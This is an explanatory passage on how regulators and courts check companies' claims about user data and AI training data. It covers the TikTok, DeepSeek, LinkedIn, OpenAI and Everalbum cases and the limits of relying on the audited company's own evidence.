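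The regulator had circulated a draft decision to its counterparts in other European countries on 21 February, before TikTok corrected its statement. TikTok also said that it had since deleted the data.

The regulator has wide legal powers, but it learned that TikTok's claim was false from TikTok itself, which controlled the servers. In its announcement, the regulator describes the denial, the correction and the deletion as things TikTok reported, and mentions no independent search of the servers. TikTok later said that it had found the data through monitoring it set up under Project Clover, its programme for protecting European users' data.

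The wording of the claim also mattered. Staff in China could remotely access European data on servers in Singapore and the United States. TikTok could have truthfully said that it did not store this data in China, but the regulator treated remote access as a transfer to China.

This remote access led to €485 million of the €530 million fine that the regulator announced on 2 May 2025. TikTok had "failed to verify, guarantee and demonstrate" that the data was as well protected as it would have been in the EU. The other €45 million was for not telling users enough about the transfers. The regulator did not have to show that the Chinese authorities had read anyone's data, because the GDPR required TikTok to show that the data was protected. In July 2025, the regulator opened a second inquiry, into the data on Chinese servers.

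### DeepSeek's transfer of prompts

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission gathered its own evidence in its case against DeepSeek, which launched its chatbot app there in January 2025. The following month, the commission said its analysis of the app had found traffic to ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. DeepSeek then suspended new downloads in South Korea.

In April, the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts and device information to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a ByteDance affiliate. DeepSeek had neither obtained users' consent nor disclosed the transfer in its privacy policy. It told the commission that it had used Volcano's services to improve security and the app's interface. The commission concluded that sending the prompts was unnecessary. DeepSeek said it had stopped sending them on 10 April.

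Investigators could trace some of the data without access to DeepSeek's servers because the app runs on the user's phone. Anyone who owns the phone can observe where the app sends data. These observations are an independent record of one part of the data's path, and they were enough to show that the app also communicated with parties other than DeepSeek.

The same method would only partly support DeepSeek's claim that the transfers had stopped. An investigator can check that a current version of the app no longer contacts Volcano. But if DeepSeek's own servers forwarded the prompts, the investigator would see only the phone's connection to DeepSeek.

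The commission also told DeepSeek to have the prompts already sent to Volcano destroyed, and to report on its compliance. Both companies were in China, so a Korean inspector had no easy way to search for copies. As with TikTok, the evidence that the data was gone had to come mainly from the company that had mishandled it.

### LinkedIn's private messages

A lawsuit against LinkedIn ended with the company's denial apparently confirmed, though in private. In 2024, LinkedIn introduced a setting that let it use members' data to train AI models, and it updated its privacy policy only afterwards. On 21 January 2025, Alessandro De La Torre, a paying member, sued the company in a federal court in California, alleging that it had disclosed customers' private messages to other companies to train AI models.

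The complaint contained no direct evidence that LinkedIn had used private messages for this purpose. The allegation was an inference from the change in policy and the way LinkedIn had introduced it. LinkedIn replied that it had never done this.

De La Torre withdrew the suit nine days after filing it. His lawyers said LinkedIn had shown them that it did not train AI on the messages. Neither side published that material, so it is unclear whether it was training records, software settings or a written explanation. The court never ruled on the claim, and De La Torre kept the right to sue again.

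The lawyers are a fairly credible audience, since they had a financial interest in continuing if the evidence was weak. But they had only days to examine it, and outsiders can't tell which records they saw or whether those records were complete. An operator that wanted to convince its other customers would have to name the records and let someone report on them.

### Searching OpenAI's training data

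In copyright suits, a court can give plaintiffs direct access to the training data. Authors including Paul Tremblay and Sarah Silverman sued OpenAI in California over the use of their books. In September 2024, the two sides agreed on an inspection protocol, which the court adopted as an order. The authors' representatives could examine training data at an OpenAI office, on a secured computer without an internet connection. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the protocol restricted recording devices and what they could copy into their notes.

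The New York Times and other newspapers arranged a similar search in their suit against OpenAI in New York. OpenAI supplied two virtual machines so that the newspapers' experts could search its training datasets for the newspapers' articles. The experts had spent more than 150 hours searching by November 2024, when OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names. The newspapers said this made the recovered material unreliable for tracing where their articles had gone.

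The newspapers told the court that they had no reason to believe the deletion was intentional. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested, and denied that any files were lost. The dispute shows a practical weakness of searching on the audited party's computers: the auditor's working papers are stored there too.

This kind of inspection can refute a denial more easily than support one, because the experts can search only the datasets OpenAI provides and need some way to know that OpenAI used no others. In a lawsuit, lawyers can check this by questioning engineers under oath and requesting internal emails, and a judge can punish a company that hides evidence. If OpenAI had published a cryptographic commitment to the data when it trained its models, the experts could also have checked that nobody had changed the data since.

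In May 2025, the court in the New York litigation also ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. The order did not cover business customers with zero data retention agreements. Until the obligation to keep new conversations ended that September, OpenAI could not keep its usual promise to delete conversations within 30 days. A customer's contract could not have prevented this, but a system that never stored the text would have had nothing to preserve.

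### Deleting Everalbum's models

The FTC ordered Everalbum to delete AI models after the company broke a promise to delete users' data. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and told users that it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts. According to the FTC's complaint, until at least October 2019 it deleted none of these photos and instead kept them indefinitely. The company had also used some users' photos to develop facial recognition technology.

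Everalbum held the photos and the records of what it had done with them. The FTC investigated, and the company settled in 2021 without admitting or denying most of the allegations, so no court tested the evidence. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts and, within 90 days, the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

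To show that it had complied, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted the models. The order also required compliance reports and let the FTC demand further documents and interview staff. It did not require an outside expert to search the company's servers.

The sworn statement identified someone who could face prosecution if it was false. This makes it more useful than an unsigned assurance on a website, particularly if former employees know what happened to the models. But Everalbum had already falsely told its users that it deleted their photos, and the FTC's main evidence of deletion was another statement from the same company.
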